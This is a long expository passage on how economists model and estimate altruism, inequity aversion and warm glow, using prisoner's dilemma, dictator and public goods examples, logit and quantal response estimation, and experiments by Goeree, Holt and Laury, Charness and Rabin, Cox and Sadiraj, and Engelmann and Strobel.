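A simple two-player version subtracts b × (share − 1/2)² from the player's own payoff. In the 5-3-1-0 game, two cooperators have equal shares and a utility of 3 each. A lone defector gets the whole total and has a utility of 5 − b/4, so cooperation is a best reply to cooperation when b is at least 8. Defection is always the best reply to defection, because it earns 1 and an equal share, while cooperation earns nothing. The result is again a coordination game, as it is for any function of this kind that makes cooperation a best reply to cooperation.

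Fehr and Schmidt (2006) explain in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* that the two models of inequity aversion differ more when there are at least three players. Suppose Ann has $4, Bo has $2 and Cy has $9. Ann has less than the average of $5, so in Ockenfels and Bolton's model she would like Bo to lose money, because that would increase her share. In the model with α and β, she compares herself with Bo directly and would like him to have more.

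Using shares also leads to strange predictions. In an ultimatum game where rejection leaves each player with a tenth of their proposed amount, rejecting an 8/2 split gives them $0.80 and $0.20, so the responder's share is 20% either way. A responder who cares only about money and shares should accept every offer, however unfair. But rejection shrinks the gap between the players from $6 to $0.60, so Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts that responders with α above 1/3 will reject this split.

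### Enjoying the gift

The economist James Andreoni developed the standard model of warm glow to explain donations to charity, in *Giving with Impure Altruism* (1989), and *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990). A donor's utility is

U = u(x, G, d),

where x is what the donor spends on themselves, G is the total that everyone provides for the public good, including through taxes, and d is the donor's own gift. EconPort's *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow* distinguishes three cases. A pure altruist cares only about x and G, an "egoistic" giver only about x and d, and an impure altruist about all three. The impure altruist's own gift counts twice, once as part of the total and once for the pleasure of giving it.

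Pure altruism implausibly implies that taxing a donor to fund a charity gives the charity no extra money, provided the tax is no larger than the donor's gift. Suppose a pure altruist has $100, other people give the charity $60, and the altruist maximises log x + log G, where x is the money they keep and G is the charity's total. Their best choice is to give $20, which leaves $80 for them and $80 for the charity. Now the government taxes the donor $10 and passes the money on to the charity. The donor can keep both amounts at $80 by cutting their gift to $10. Every division they can now choose was also available before the tax, so they still prefer this one.

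An impure altruist gets a warm glow from giving but not from paying a tax. If the donor above also gets a warm glow of 4/15 × log d, they give $40 before the tax, and the charity has $100. The same $10 tax reduces their gift to about $33.40, so the charity has about $103.40. Cutting the gift by the full $10 would keep the charity's total at $100, but the donor would lose some of the pleasure of giving.

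Fehr and Schmidt report in their 2006 survey that tax-funded provision displaces rather little private giving. Pure altruism also implies that the share of people who contribute to a public good shrinks toward zero as the economy grows. Andreoni notes that it therefore poorly describes organisations such as National Public Radio and the American Red Cross, which have many donors.

Incomplete displacement does not prove a warm glow, though. Andreoni and Payne argue that charities do less fundraising when they receive government grants. Donations could then fall because fewer people are asked to give, whatever their motives. The term "warm glow" also explains little by itself. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Charitable Giving*, describe it as something of a black box that can include sympathy, guilt, a wish to follow norms, and social approval.

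In the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest version of warm glow adds a fixed bonus g to a player's utility whenever they cooperate. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives 3 + g and defecting gives 5, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting when g is at least 2. Against a defector, cooperating gives g and defecting gives 1, so g needs to be at least 1. At g = 1.5, the transformed game is as follows.

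| Utilities at g = 1.5 | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4.5, 4.5 | 1.5, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

This is an anti-coordination game, like the one that a fixed altruism weight of 1/2 produces. The warm-glow thresholds are T − R against a cooperator and P − S against a defector, and the altruism threshold is higher against whichever opponent has the higher warm-glow threshold. So in any single prisoner's dilemma, players with medium altruism weights and players with medium warm glows face the same type of game.

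Changing the benefit of cooperation without changing its cost shifts the altruism thresholds but not the warm-glow thresholds. If the payoffs are 8, 6, 1 and 0, cooperating still costs 2 or 1, so the warm-glow thresholds stay the same. But it now brings the other player 6 or 7 instead of 3 or 4, so the altruism thresholds fall from 2/3 and 1/4 to 1/3 and 1/7. A fixed bonus also matters less when the stakes are higher. If all the payoffs are multiplied by ten, g must be ten times as large to have the same effect, while the altruism thresholds stay the same.

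In Andreoni's model, the glow depends on how much the donor gives. That amount is ambiguous in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 and the other player gains 3. If the glow is proportional to what the player gives up, a player needs the same strength of feeling to cooperate with a defector as with a cooperator. If it is proportional to what the other player gains, it adds the same amount to utility as an altruism weight does, so warm glow and altruism cannot be distinguished from choices in this game.

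Warm glow, a bonus for cooperating, cannot explain why responders reject low offers, because rejecting gives nobody anything. A model therefore needs another motive besides warm glow to explain all the standard experiments.

### One function for several motives

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, object that the games that seem to support inequity aversion leave people few other ways to be unselfish. A responder who rejects a low offer reduces inequality, but also retaliates against the person who made the offer. To compare the explanations, Charness and Rabin use a function that can represent several of them:

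U = (1 − w) × π(own) + w × π(other).

The weight w is ρ when the player is ahead and σ when they are behind. If the other player has misbehaved, it falls by θ, which measures reciprocity. When payoffs are equal, ρ and σ make no difference. Because the player's own payoff has weight 1 − w, w corresponds to an altruism weight of w/(1 − w). Without reciprocity, the main theories differ only in the values they allow for ρ and σ.

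| Motive | Values of ρ and σ |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | ρ = σ = 0 |
| Fixed altruism weight a | ρ = σ = a/(1 + a) |
| Wanting to come out ahead | σ ≤ ρ ≤ 0 |
| Inequity aversion | σ < 0 < ρ < 1 |
| Social welfare | 0 < σ ≤ ρ ≤ 1 |

Fehr and Schmidt's formula is the special case of the function where ρ = β and σ = −α. People with social-welfare preferences always like others to have more, but care most about whoever has least. The function cannot represent warm glow because it depends only on payoffs and on whether the other player has misbehaved.

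In the 5-3-1-0 game, cooperation is a best reply to cooperation when ρ is at least 0.4, and to defection when σ is at least 0.2. A player with ρ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1 therefore wants to match the other player's move, although they never wish anyone harm. Reciprocity can have the same effect. If ρ and σ are both 0.5 and defecting counts as misbehaviour, a θ above 0.3 stops the player from cooperating with a defector. A responder who regards an 8/2 offer as misbehaviour rejects it if θ exceeds σ by more than 1/3. The modeller has to decide what counts as misbehaviour, because the function does not specify it.

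Charness and Rabin also have a version for any number of players. A player puts a weight of 1 − γ on their own payoff and γ on a measure of social welfare:

δ × (lowest payoff) + (1 − δ) × (total payoff).

At δ = 0, this is the linear altruism rule with a = γ. At δ = 1, the player cares only about their own payoff and the lowest payoff. In the 5-3-1-0 game, this player cooperates with a cooperator when γ is at least 0.4 but never with a defector, because a lone cooperator gets the lowest payoff. Concern for the worst-off can produce the same choices as inequity aversion in the prisoner's dilemma.

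The two motives lead to different choices when a gift leaves the recipient richer than the giver. In one of Charness and Rabin's games, a player chooses either 400 for each person or 375 for themselves and 750 for the other. Giving up 25 to bring the other player 350 requires an altruism weight of only 1/14. Someone who dislikes inequality should refuse, because the gift costs them money and puts them behind, but about half of the subjects made it. The table compares this gift with the 5-3-1-0 game, leaving out reciprocity. The payoffs are in different units, so the values of g in the last column can't be compared with those in the first two.

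| Model | Cooperate with a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Give up 25 so that a richer player gains 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Never | Never | Never |
| Fixed altruism weight | a ≥ 2/3 | a ≥ 1/4 | a ≥ 1/14 |
| Inequity aversion with α and β | β ≥ 0.4 | Never | Never |
| Inequity aversion based on shares | If the dislike of unequal shares is strong enough | Never | Never |
| Warm glow as a fixed bonus | g ≥ 2 | g ≥ 1 | g ≥ 25 |
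| Separate weights when ahead and behind | ρ ≥ 0.4 | σ ≥ 0.2 | σ ≥ 1/15 |

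## Estimating the weight from choices and telling altruism from error

The thresholds derived so far assume that players never make mistakes. In the 5-3-1-0 game, someone with an altruism weight of 0.67 should always cooperate with a cooperator and someone with a weight of 0.66 never should, but nobody is that consistent. Levine looked for weights that would make the observed choices optimal. Researchers now usually assume that people sometimes pick an option they value less, and estimate the weight that makes the observed choices most likely.

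### From a utility difference to a probability

Suppose a person can give up $1 so that a stranger gets $3. With altruism weight a, giving changes the person's utility by 3a − 1. The logit rule turns this difference into a probability:

P(give) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ(3a − 1)))

The choice precision is μ. At a = 1/2 the utility difference is 0.5, so the person gives 50% of the time if μ = 0, 62% if μ = 1 and 92% if μ = 5. Mistakes are rarer when they cost more. At μ = 1, a selfish person gives 27% of the time when giving costs $1, but only 5% when it costs $3. With more than two options, the probability of each is proportional to e^(μU).

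One way to derive the rule is to add a random shock to each option's utility and assume that the person chooses the option with the highest total. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998), in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, point out that the shocks could be mistakes or real changes in what people want that the researcher cannot see. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so a low precision doesn't prove that people are confused. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* notes that the model is not testable unless the modeller restricts the shocks in advance.

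The precision, μ, depends on the unit of utility. If a researcher records payoffs in cents instead of dollars, μ becomes 100 times smaller, even though the choices are no more prone to error. Many papers instead use μ for the amount of error, which is 1 divided by the precision.

The likelihood of a set of choices is the probability that the model assigns to all of them together. If 40 of 100 people give and each gives with probability P, the logarithm of the likelihood is

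40 × log P + 60 × log(1 − P).

The log-likelihood is highest at P = 0.4, where it equals −67.3. At P = 0.5 it is −69.3. Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the values of a and μ that maximize it. The search can fail if the model leaves out error. A model of selfish players who never make mistakes gives cooperation a probability of zero, so one cooperator makes the likelihood of the whole data set zero.

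### Adding beliefs

In the 5-3-1-0 game, the utility of cooperating also depends on the probability q that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is better than defecting by

q(3a − 2) + (1 − q)(4a − 1) = 4a − 1 − q(1 + a).

In a logit equilibrium, players choose by the logit rule and their beliefs are correct, so q equals the actual cooperation rate p:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−μ(4a − 1 − p(1 + a)))).

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced logit equilibrium in 1995 as one form of quantal response equilibrium. At μ = 0, everyone chooses at random. As μ grows without limit, the logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria. In *Estimating Quantal Response Equilibrium in an attacker-defender game*, Bland (2022) cites as an advantage that the model permits a likelihood function, which Nash equilibrium sometimes does not.

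The rate p appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer has to search for it. The obvious method is to guess a rate, work out how players would respond, and repeat with the resulting rate. *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium* warns that this does not always converge. With precise players in the 5-3-1-0 game, a guess that is slightly too high can produce a rate that is far too low, and the next rate is then far too high.

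### One cooperation rate, many explanations

Suppose 40% of players cooperate in the 5-3-1-0 game and everyone expects this. The utility difference is then 3.6a − 1.4. The logit rule produces a rate of 40% when μ times this difference equals log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.405:

μ(3.6a − 1.4) = −0.405.

One equation cannot determine both a and μ. Players with a = 0.28 and μ = 1 fit the data perfectly, and so do selfish players with μ = 0.29. Observing a million more players would make the 40% figure more precise but would not help to choose between these explanations.

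A second game can help tell altruism from error. One example is the earlier game with payoffs of 8, 6, 1 and 0, which changes the benefit of cooperating but not its cost. The table shows the logit equilibrium in each game for four pairs of values.

| Altruism weight a | Precision μ | Cooperation with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Cooperation with payoffs 8, 6, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 40% | 40% |
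| 0.2 | 0.60 | 40% | 47% |
| 0.28 | 1 | 40% | 56% |
| 0.35 | 2.9 | 40% | 77% |

Altruists respond to an extra benefit to others, while selfish players who make errors ignore it. To measure a, an experiment must therefore vary the benefit to others separately from the cost to the giver. Raising the return on an ordinary public good changes both, since each contributor also gets more of their own money back.

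Differences between people could also explain the 40%. If 40% of players have weights above 0.39 and the rest have lower ones, the rate is 40% even if nobody makes a mistake. A researcher who fits one weight to everyone would mistake these differences for error. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs several choices from each person.

### An experiment that separates cost from benefit

Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, designed a public goods experiment to solve this problem. They gave 32 students from two American universities 25 tokens in each of ten games, played in groups of two or four. Students earned 5 cents for each token they kept. Each token they contributed paid them an "internal return" of 2 or 4 cents, so giving cost 3 cents or 1 cent, and paid each other member of the group an "external return" of between 2 and 12 cents. The students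 made all ten decisions without learning what anyone else had done, and a die roll then determined which decision counted for money.

In the linear model, the others' contributions add the same amount to the utility of every choice, so they cancel out of the logit rule and the researchers don't need to know what students expected the others to contribute.

The best fit had an altruism weight of 0.10 (standard error 0.01) and an error parameter of 19 cents, which is a precision of 5.3 per dollar. The table compares the average contributions with those implied by these values.

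| Cost of giving a token | Total benefit to others | Group size | Average tokens given | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 2 cents | 2 | 6.7 | 10.2 |
| 1 cent | 4 cents | 2 | 12.4 | 10.7 |
| 1 cent | 6 cents | 2 | 11.7 | 11.3 |
| 1 cent | 6 cents | 4 | 10.7 | 11.3 |
| 1 cent | 12 cents | 2 | 14.5 | 13.1 |
| 1 cent | 12 cents | 4 | 10.6 | 13.1 |
| 1 cent | 18 cents | 4 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
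| 3 cents | 6 cents | 2 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| 3 cents | 6 cents | 4 | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| 3 cents | 18 cents | 4 | 10.5 | 9.1 |

Students gave more when giving cost them less and, on the whole, when it helped others more. Error alone could produce the effect of cost but not the effect of the benefit to others. Selfish players with the same error would give 9.6 tokens in every game with a cost of 1 cent and 5.4 in every game with a cost of 3 cents, regardless of how much giving helped others.

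Most of the giving in the fitted model still comes from error. With a weight of 0.10 and no error, a student would contribute everything in the three games where a 1-cent gift brings others at least 12 cents, and nothing in the other seven. Students actually contributed between 4.9 and 12.4 tokens on average in those seven games. Anyone who attributed all of this giving to altruism would greatly overestimate the weight.

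Replacing altruism with a warm glow for each token given lowered the log-likelihood from −1011.3 to −1020.2. Treating each student's ten choices as independent, as this calculation does, makes the choices about 7,000 times as likely under altruism, which is too high. When Goeree and colleagues included both motives, the estimated warm glow was slightly negative and not significant. They also tried Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion and got an α of −0.22, which means students liked it when richer people gained.

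The linear model predicts that students will give the same amount whether one person receives the whole benefit or three people share it. But in each of the three pairs of games with the same cost and total benefit, students gave more when one person received it all. A nonlinear version, in which a player maximises a weighted sum of the logarithms of their own and the others' expected earnings, correctly predicts the direction of the difference in all three pairs. It also did better with 12 new students in groups of two, four and twelve, where the linear model overestimated the effect of increasing group size from four to twelve.

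### What errors can and cannot produce

Goeree and colleagues built on Anderson and colleagues' theory of how altruism and error each affect contributions in public goods games. In this theory, when players are selfish, a higher return raises contributions because players lose less money when they contribute by mistake, but group size has no effect. When players care about each other's payoffs, contributions also rise with group size because each contribution helps more people.

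In this theory, the average contribution always lies between what players would give without error and half of what they have. In the games above, selfish players who make errors can therefore never average more than 12.5 of their 25 tokens. The students averaged more than that in two games, with 14.5 and 14.3 tokens.

Errors should also reduce contributions when the selfish choice is to give a lot, as it can be when each additional unit of a public good brings less benefit than the last. Anderson and colleagues cite an experiment by Isaac and Walker in which groups gave more than the selfish prediction when it was low and less when it was high. Altruism cannot explain giving less than the selfish prediction, so this result is some of the clearest evidence that errors affect contributions.

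Anderson and colleagues also fitted their model to 1,640 earlier choices by people in groups of 4, 10 and 40, and estimated an altruism weight of 0.067. When each dollar contributed returned 30 cents to every member, contributions rose from 6% to 23% to 58% as the groups got larger. In a group of 40, contributing a dollar costs the giver 70 cents and brings the others $11.70, which is worth 78 cents to someone with this weight. Even a small weight can therefore justify giving everything in a large group.

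Two things weaken this evidence. The same groups played ten rounds together, so members could have contributed to encourage others to do the same. The effect of group size also disappeared when each dollar contributed returned 75 cents, and an estimate from those games alone shows no altruism.

### When people see only one game

The students in Goeree and colleagues' experiment saw all ten games on the same handout, and most of them changed at least one answer before handing it in. Seeing a benefit of 2 cents next to one of 12 cents may itself suggest to students that they should give more when the benefit is larger.

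Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, avoided this problem by giving each participant a single decision. In their main study, each member of a group of four got back either 40% or 80% of every contribution. Doubling the return changed average contributions by −0.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.4 to 5.0. When they also halved the endowment, contributions were 4.7 points higher, which was not significant either.

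When Goeree and colleagues made the same change in returns for groups of four, contributions rose from 4.9 to 10.6 tokens, or by 23 percentage points. The fitted model predicts an even larger rise.

The null result is hard to explain by either altruism or error. Doubling the return reduced the cost of giving from 60% to 20% of the contribution, so even selfish people who make logit errors should have given more. The result suggests that people with only one decision hardly weigh the returns, perhaps because they have nothing to compare them with. If so, the weight of 0.10 may reflect how people compare games more than how much they care about strangers. But the result may not extend to other games. Struwe and colleagues cite two studies of single prisoner's dilemmas in which people cooperated more when mutual cooperation paid more.

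### How much giving is confusion

The logit rule assumes that people understand the game and choose imperfectly. Some critics think many contributors don't understand it at all. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, varied whether players could see their own earnings and what others had contributed. Contributions fell most when players could see their earnings, whether or not they could see others' contributions. Most players also showed confusion about the payoffs when grouped with computers, and most said they wanted to make as much money as possible. On this account, people contribute because they think it will earn them more money, and they stop when they learn that it doesn't.

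In reply, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that confusion cannot explain cooperation. Their players had to answer a quiz correctly before starting, and only 2.5% to 4% then failed a question about how to maximise their earnings. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, object that 74% of the players in one of the two studies still failed a different question, which asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what others contribute. The correct answer is that it does not. They also cite a study of 2,042 people in which about 40% misunderstood the game after passing a quiz. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues' own players gave substantial amounts to computers, and that the experiment had no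 comparison group with a shorter quiz.

Giving to computers does not prove confusion, since people could be following a habit or a norm of contributing. Struwe and colleagues also found signs of understanding that random guessing would not produce. People who said they wanted to increase everyone's welfare gave about 24 percentage points more than others, and those who mentioned selfish reasons gave about 6 points less.

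Confusion can also make people look less generous. Fosgaard and Wengström report that people misunderstand what is best for the group as well as what is best for themselves. An altruist who doesn't realise that contributing helps others will keep their money. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared a standard game with one where players had limited information, and concluded that confusion doesn't necessarily inflate estimates of cooperation.

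So confusion seems common, and the share of people who contribute is a poor measure of altruism. The estimate of 0.10 is less vulnerable to confusion because it depends on how giving changes with the benefit to others. Confusion would inflate it only if confused people gave more when that benefit rose. They might if they mistook the external return for their own, or took a large number as a hint that they should contribute.

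### Beliefs and dictators

In most games, an estimate of a also depends on what the researcher assumes about players' beliefs. Suppose again that 40% of players cooperate in the 5-3-1-0 game, and that we know μ = 1. If players expect 20% of others to cooperate, the estimate of a is 0.21. If they expect 60%, it is 0.35. Players who expect more cooperation need more altruism to cooperate themselves, because the threshold in this game is higher against a cooperator than against a defector.

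The linear public goods game avoids this problem only if people have a fixed altruism weight. Such people would ignore what others contribute. However, Struwe and colleagues found that participants who expected one percentage point more from others gave between 0.63 and 1.03 points more. If students in Goeree and colleagues' experiment expected others to give more when the external return was high, and wanted to match them, the estimated altruism weight would have included this reciprocity. Researchers can ask people what they expect, although asking could affect their choices. Struwe and colleagues asked some participants before they contributed and others afterwards, and found no systematic difference.

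In a dictator game the other player makes no choice, so beliefs about that player cannot distort the estimate. But errors in the usual dictator game look like generosity, because a selfish dictator can only err by giving something. Selfish dictators who divide $10 in whole dollars with a precision of 0.38 per dollar would give $2 on average, which is about what real dictators give. To measure altruism, the experimenter has to vary how much the recipient gets for each dollar given. Dictator games also don't show how people treat someone who has been kind or unkind to them.

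### Curved utility

The curved utility functions that explain partial gifts in the dictator game create another way to get the weight wrong. Gauriot, Heger and Slonim (2020), in *Altruism or Diminishing Marginal Utility?*, use the function

U = (1 − w) × π(own)^(1 − r)/(1 − r) + w × π(other)^(1 − s)/(1 − s).

The numbers r and s, both below 1, measure how quickly extra money loses value to the dictator when the dictator keeps it (r) and when the recipient gets it (s). Researchers usually assume r = s, but a dictator whose own money loses value quickly will give more away, even if they don't care more about the recipient.

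Gauriot and colleagues simulated 60 dictators who each made 50 choices. The true value of w was 0.5, which corresponds to an altruism weight of 1. They then estimated w assuming that r = s. When r was 0.7 and s was 0.3, the estimate was 47.5% too high on average, equivalent to a weight of about 2.8. When r was 0.1 and s was 0.3, it was 29.2% too low, equivalent to a weight of about 0.55. Since the simulation included 3,000 choices, the bias came from the wrong assumption rather than a lack of data.

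This matters most in comparisons between groups. A rich person may give more than a poor one because they need the money less. Gauriot and colleagues describe a field experiment in which wealthier households behaved more generously, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for how much the money mattered to each household. Gauriot and colleagues propose measuring curvature with separate tasks, or at least testing whether r and s are equal before assuming that they are.

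### Individuals and types

The weight can differ widely between people, even when the average is small. When Goeree and colleagues estimated a separate weight for each student, the estimates ranged from −0.5 to 0.45, with a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.24. Six of the 29 estimates were negative, but only one of the six was significantly different from zero. The individual weights predicted the average contribution in each game slightly less well than the common weight did.

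The other three students never gave anything, so Goeree and colleagues left them out. Maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of their weights, because more spite always makes a gift less likely. A weight of 0 fits their choices well, but −1 fits better and −10 better still.

One remedy is a finite mixture model, which assumes that people belong to a few types, each with its own weight. Suppose half of people are selfish and the other half have a weight of 1/2, and everyone has a precision of 2. When offered the chance to give up $1 so that a stranger gets $3, selfish people give 12% of the time and altruists 73% of the time. Someone who gives in a single such choice has an 86% chance of being an altruist. The chance is 92% for someone who gives in two out of three choices and over 99% for someone who gives in all three. The researcher estimates the weights and group sizes together, by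 averaging the likelihood of each person's whole set of choices over the types. The types are a simplification, and the researcher has to decide how many there are.

A hierarchical model instead assumes that weights vary continuously across people. Goeree and colleagues fitted a normal distribution and estimated a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.14. The separate estimates are more spread out, as expected, because each is based on ten choices and so reflects chance as well as the person's altruism.

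In the Bayesian version, the researcher begins with a prior distribution for each unknown and updates it using the data. Each person's estimate combines their own choices with what is known about everyone else, so erratic choosers end up closer to the average. The students who never gave would get low but finite weights. This method cannot separate altruism from error if the design doesn't. Given only the 40% cooperation rate, it would still produce a single best estimate of a, but the prior would determine where that estimate fell on the curve of equally good answers.

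### Shortcuts and newer methods

Computing an equilibrium for every trial value of a and μ can be slow, so many researchers instead take the observed choice rates as players' beliefs, calculate what each option would have earned, and fit the logit rule to those payoffs. If the data match a logit equilibrium exactly, as in the 40% example, both methods give the same answer. Otherwise they can differ greatly, according to *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2024).

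One example is a lopsided version of matching pennies. In the Nash equilibrium, the first player chooses Up 50% of the time and the second chooses Left 20% of the time. In the last four rounds of an experiment by Jack Ochs, the actual rates were 45.5% and 28.5%. The full method estimates infinite precision, since the nearest point on its curve is the Nash equilibrium. The shortcut estimates a precision of zero. Because the first player chose Up slightly less than half the time, Left was the better choice for the second player, who mostly chose Right, so the shortcut rates play close to equilibrium as worse than guessing.

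A mistake in the precision can affect other estimates too. Bland and Turocy simulated auctions in which bidders got a bonus of 1 from winning. With very precise bidders, the shortcut's median estimate of the bonus was 0.957 in one version of the auction and 1.004 in another, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the bonus differed between them. Altruism enters utility in a similar way, so the same could happen when comparing altruism weights across games. In two-player games, the full method is fast enough that Bland and Turocy see little or no reason to use the shortcut.

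In *Application*, a textbook chapter on players with discrete types, Bland therefore computes the equilibrium itself instead of using the shortcut from his earlier work. *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation* (Bland, 2026) presents a Bayesian method that also works when a game has several equilibria. Bland demonstrates it on a version of Chicken, an anti-coordination game. The 5-3-1-0 payoffs also produce an anti-coordination game when the altruism weight is 1/2.

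### What would show that the weight is a preference

The most direct way to tell altruism from confusion would be to repeat Goeree and colleagues' ten games with computers as the other group members. People who care about others' earnings have no reason to respond to the external return when nobody receives it. If the estimated weight fell from 0.10 to about zero, confusion could not explain the original result. If it stayed at 0.10, it would reflect something other than concern for people. A value in between would be the amount to subtract from 0.10 to estimate the weight on altruism.

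One group of participants would each have to make many choices, so that the researcher could separate differences between people from error. In some of these choices, the selfish option should lie in the middle of the range, so that mistakes could make a person look either generous or spiteful. A second group should see only one game each, because a weight that appears only when people compare games would not apply to someone who faces a single decision. The researcher should also ask what people expect of each other and measure how quickly money loses its value to them. Some choices should be left out of the estimation and predicted with the fitted weight, because a model with enough types and curves can fit almost any choices used to estimate it.

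## Experiments that separate altruism from inequity aversion and warm glow

Altruism, inequity aversion and warm glow (the enjoyment of giving) all lead people to share money with a poorer person. To tell them apart, experimenters need choices where these motives lead to different behavior. A gift that raises the total payoff but leaves the recipient richer than the giver appeals to an altruist but should put off an inequity-averse person, who dislikes being behind. Only someone who enjoys giving would want to make a gift that costs them money and adds nothing to what the recipient gets.

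### Gifts that leave the giver behind

Charness and Rabin ran 29 games with 467 people in Barcelona and Berkeley, including the one in which about half the subjects gave up 25 units to help the other player, even though this left them with less than that player. In another game, people chose between 400 for each player and 400 for themselves with 750 for the other. About a third chose the equal payoffs. Some of them may simply hate to lose, so a third is an upper limit on the share who were inequity averse in this game. In a third game, people could take 200 and leave the other player with 800, or leave both with nothing, and none of the 36 subjects chose the equal outcome.

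Subjects were far less willing to give up 100 so that the other player gained 400 if this left them with less than the other player. Charness and Rabin estimate that people who are ahead put a large weight on the other player's payoff. If the other player has not treated them badly, people who are behind put a weight close to zero on it, whereas inequity aversion requires a negative weight.

Charness and Rabin do not claim to have disproved inequity aversion, partly because Fehr and Schmidt's explanation requires only about 40% of people to have it. They also warn that their procedures may make comparisons with other experiments difficult. Each person made two to eight choices, usually in both roles, and only one or two of those choices counted for money.

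Cox and Sadiraj (2005), in *Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences*, ran a simpler test. A dictator and a recipient each started with $10, and every dollar the dictator sent became $3, so any gift left the dictator with less than the recipient. Sending $1, for example, left the dictator with $9 and the recipient with $13. Both models of inequity aversion predict that nobody will give, but 19 of 30 dictators did, and the average gift was $3.60. The experimenters could not tell who had sent what, so dictators had little reason to impress them. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues had earlier found an average gift of $1 in a dictator game with the same kind of anonymity, where each dollar sent gave the recipient only one dollar.

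The result is also hard to explain with a fixed altruism weight. Under that model, dictators with a weight above 1/3 would send all $10 and everyone else would send nothing, but about half the dictators sent something in between.

A second experiment gave stronger evidence against the fixed weight. Each of 33 dictators chose one of three ways to pay a group of four. The dictator's own payoff and the lowest payoff in the group were the same in all three, but the total differed. Anyone who puts the same positive weight on each of the others should choose the highest total, and so should anyone with Charness and Rabin's mixture of concern for the total and for the worst-off, but only five dictators did. In a third experiment, the total stayed the same and the lowest payoff varied, and only two of 32 dictators chose the option best for the worst-off person. In both experiments, the predicted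 choice left the second-poorest member of the group with less money, and dictators seem to have cared about that.

Cox and Sadiraj therefore propose "egocentric altruism". People with this motive always like others to have more, but they value each extra dollar less the more its owner already has, and they give people who are behind at least as much weight as people who are ahead. The motive is egocentric because, when two divisions differ only in who gets the larger share, a person prefers to get it themselves. The model is consistent with 28 of the 33 choices in the second experiment, but this is weak support because Cox and Sadiraj devised the model after seeing the data and it ruled out only one of the three options.

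### Dividing money among three people

With three people, an experimenter can hold the chooser's own payoff fixed while motives other than self-interest favor different divisions. Engelmann and Strobel (2004) did this in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, which they ran in introductory economics lectures at Humboldt University in Berlin. Most students made a single choice among three divisions of money before learning which of the three people they would be. Their choice counted only if they were assigned the role of person 2.

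In one game, the option that was best for the poorest person also had the highest total payoff, and 84% of 68 students chose it. In a second game, helping the poorest person lowered the total payoff, and only 37% of another 68 students did so. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that people will help the poorest person in both games, so it cannot explain the drop.

The next table shows four more games, with 30 students in each. Payoffs are in Deutsche Marks, worth about 50 cents each, and option A always has the highest total payoff. The predictions come from Fehr and Schmidt's model.

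| Game | Chooser gets | Others get in A | Others get in B | Others get in C | Inequity aversion predicts | Share choosing A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy game | 8 | 16 and 5 | 13 and 3 | 10 and 1 | C | 70%, 27%, 3% |
| Rich game | 12 | 11 and 2 | 8 and 3 | 5 and 4 | A | 27%, 20%, 53% |
| Poor game | 4 | 14 and 5 | 11 and 6 | 8 and 7 | C | 60%, 7%, 33% |
| Tax game | 9 | 21 and 3 | 17 and 4 | 13 and 5 | C | 40%, 23%, 37% |

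In the envy game, someone who minds being behind more than being ahead should choose option C, which takes money from the poorest person to take even more from the richest, but only one student did. In a variant, C paid the chooser 9 marks and option A paid 7, so self-interest also favoured C, but 23 of 30 students chose A, giving up 2 marks so that the other two people got 10 more between them.

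In the rich game, most students raised the poorest person's payoff from 2 to 4, even though this lowered the total and widened the gaps overall. The poor game removes the motive to help the poorest person, because that person is always the chooser. In this game, A gives the highest total and C gives the smallest gaps. Eighteen students chose A and 10 chose C, but with so few students the difference is not statistically significant.

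Engelmann and Strobel then fitted a logit model to the pooled choices. An extra mark for the poorest person multiplied the odds of choosing an option by about 1.5, and an extra mark in the group's total payoff multiplied them by about 1.2. Payoff gaps had no significant effect.

This regression is less decisive than it looks because its results depend on which variable is left out. In a group of three, the sum of the gaps to richer people minus the sum of the gaps to poorer people always equals the group's total minus three times the chooser's own payoff. The model therefore cannot include all four quantities, and Engelmann and Strobel left out the chooser's own payoff. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005) report in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences* that the economist Mathias Erlei re-estimated the regression with other omissions. The total and the chooser's own payoff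 became insignificant when he left out the gap to poorer people. The chooser's own payoff and the gap to richer people became highly significant when he left out the total. Engelmann and Strobel's second version includes both the total and the chooser's own payoff, and it still finds an effect of the total and none of the gaps. But it can include both only by assuming that people mind being ahead exactly as much as being behind.

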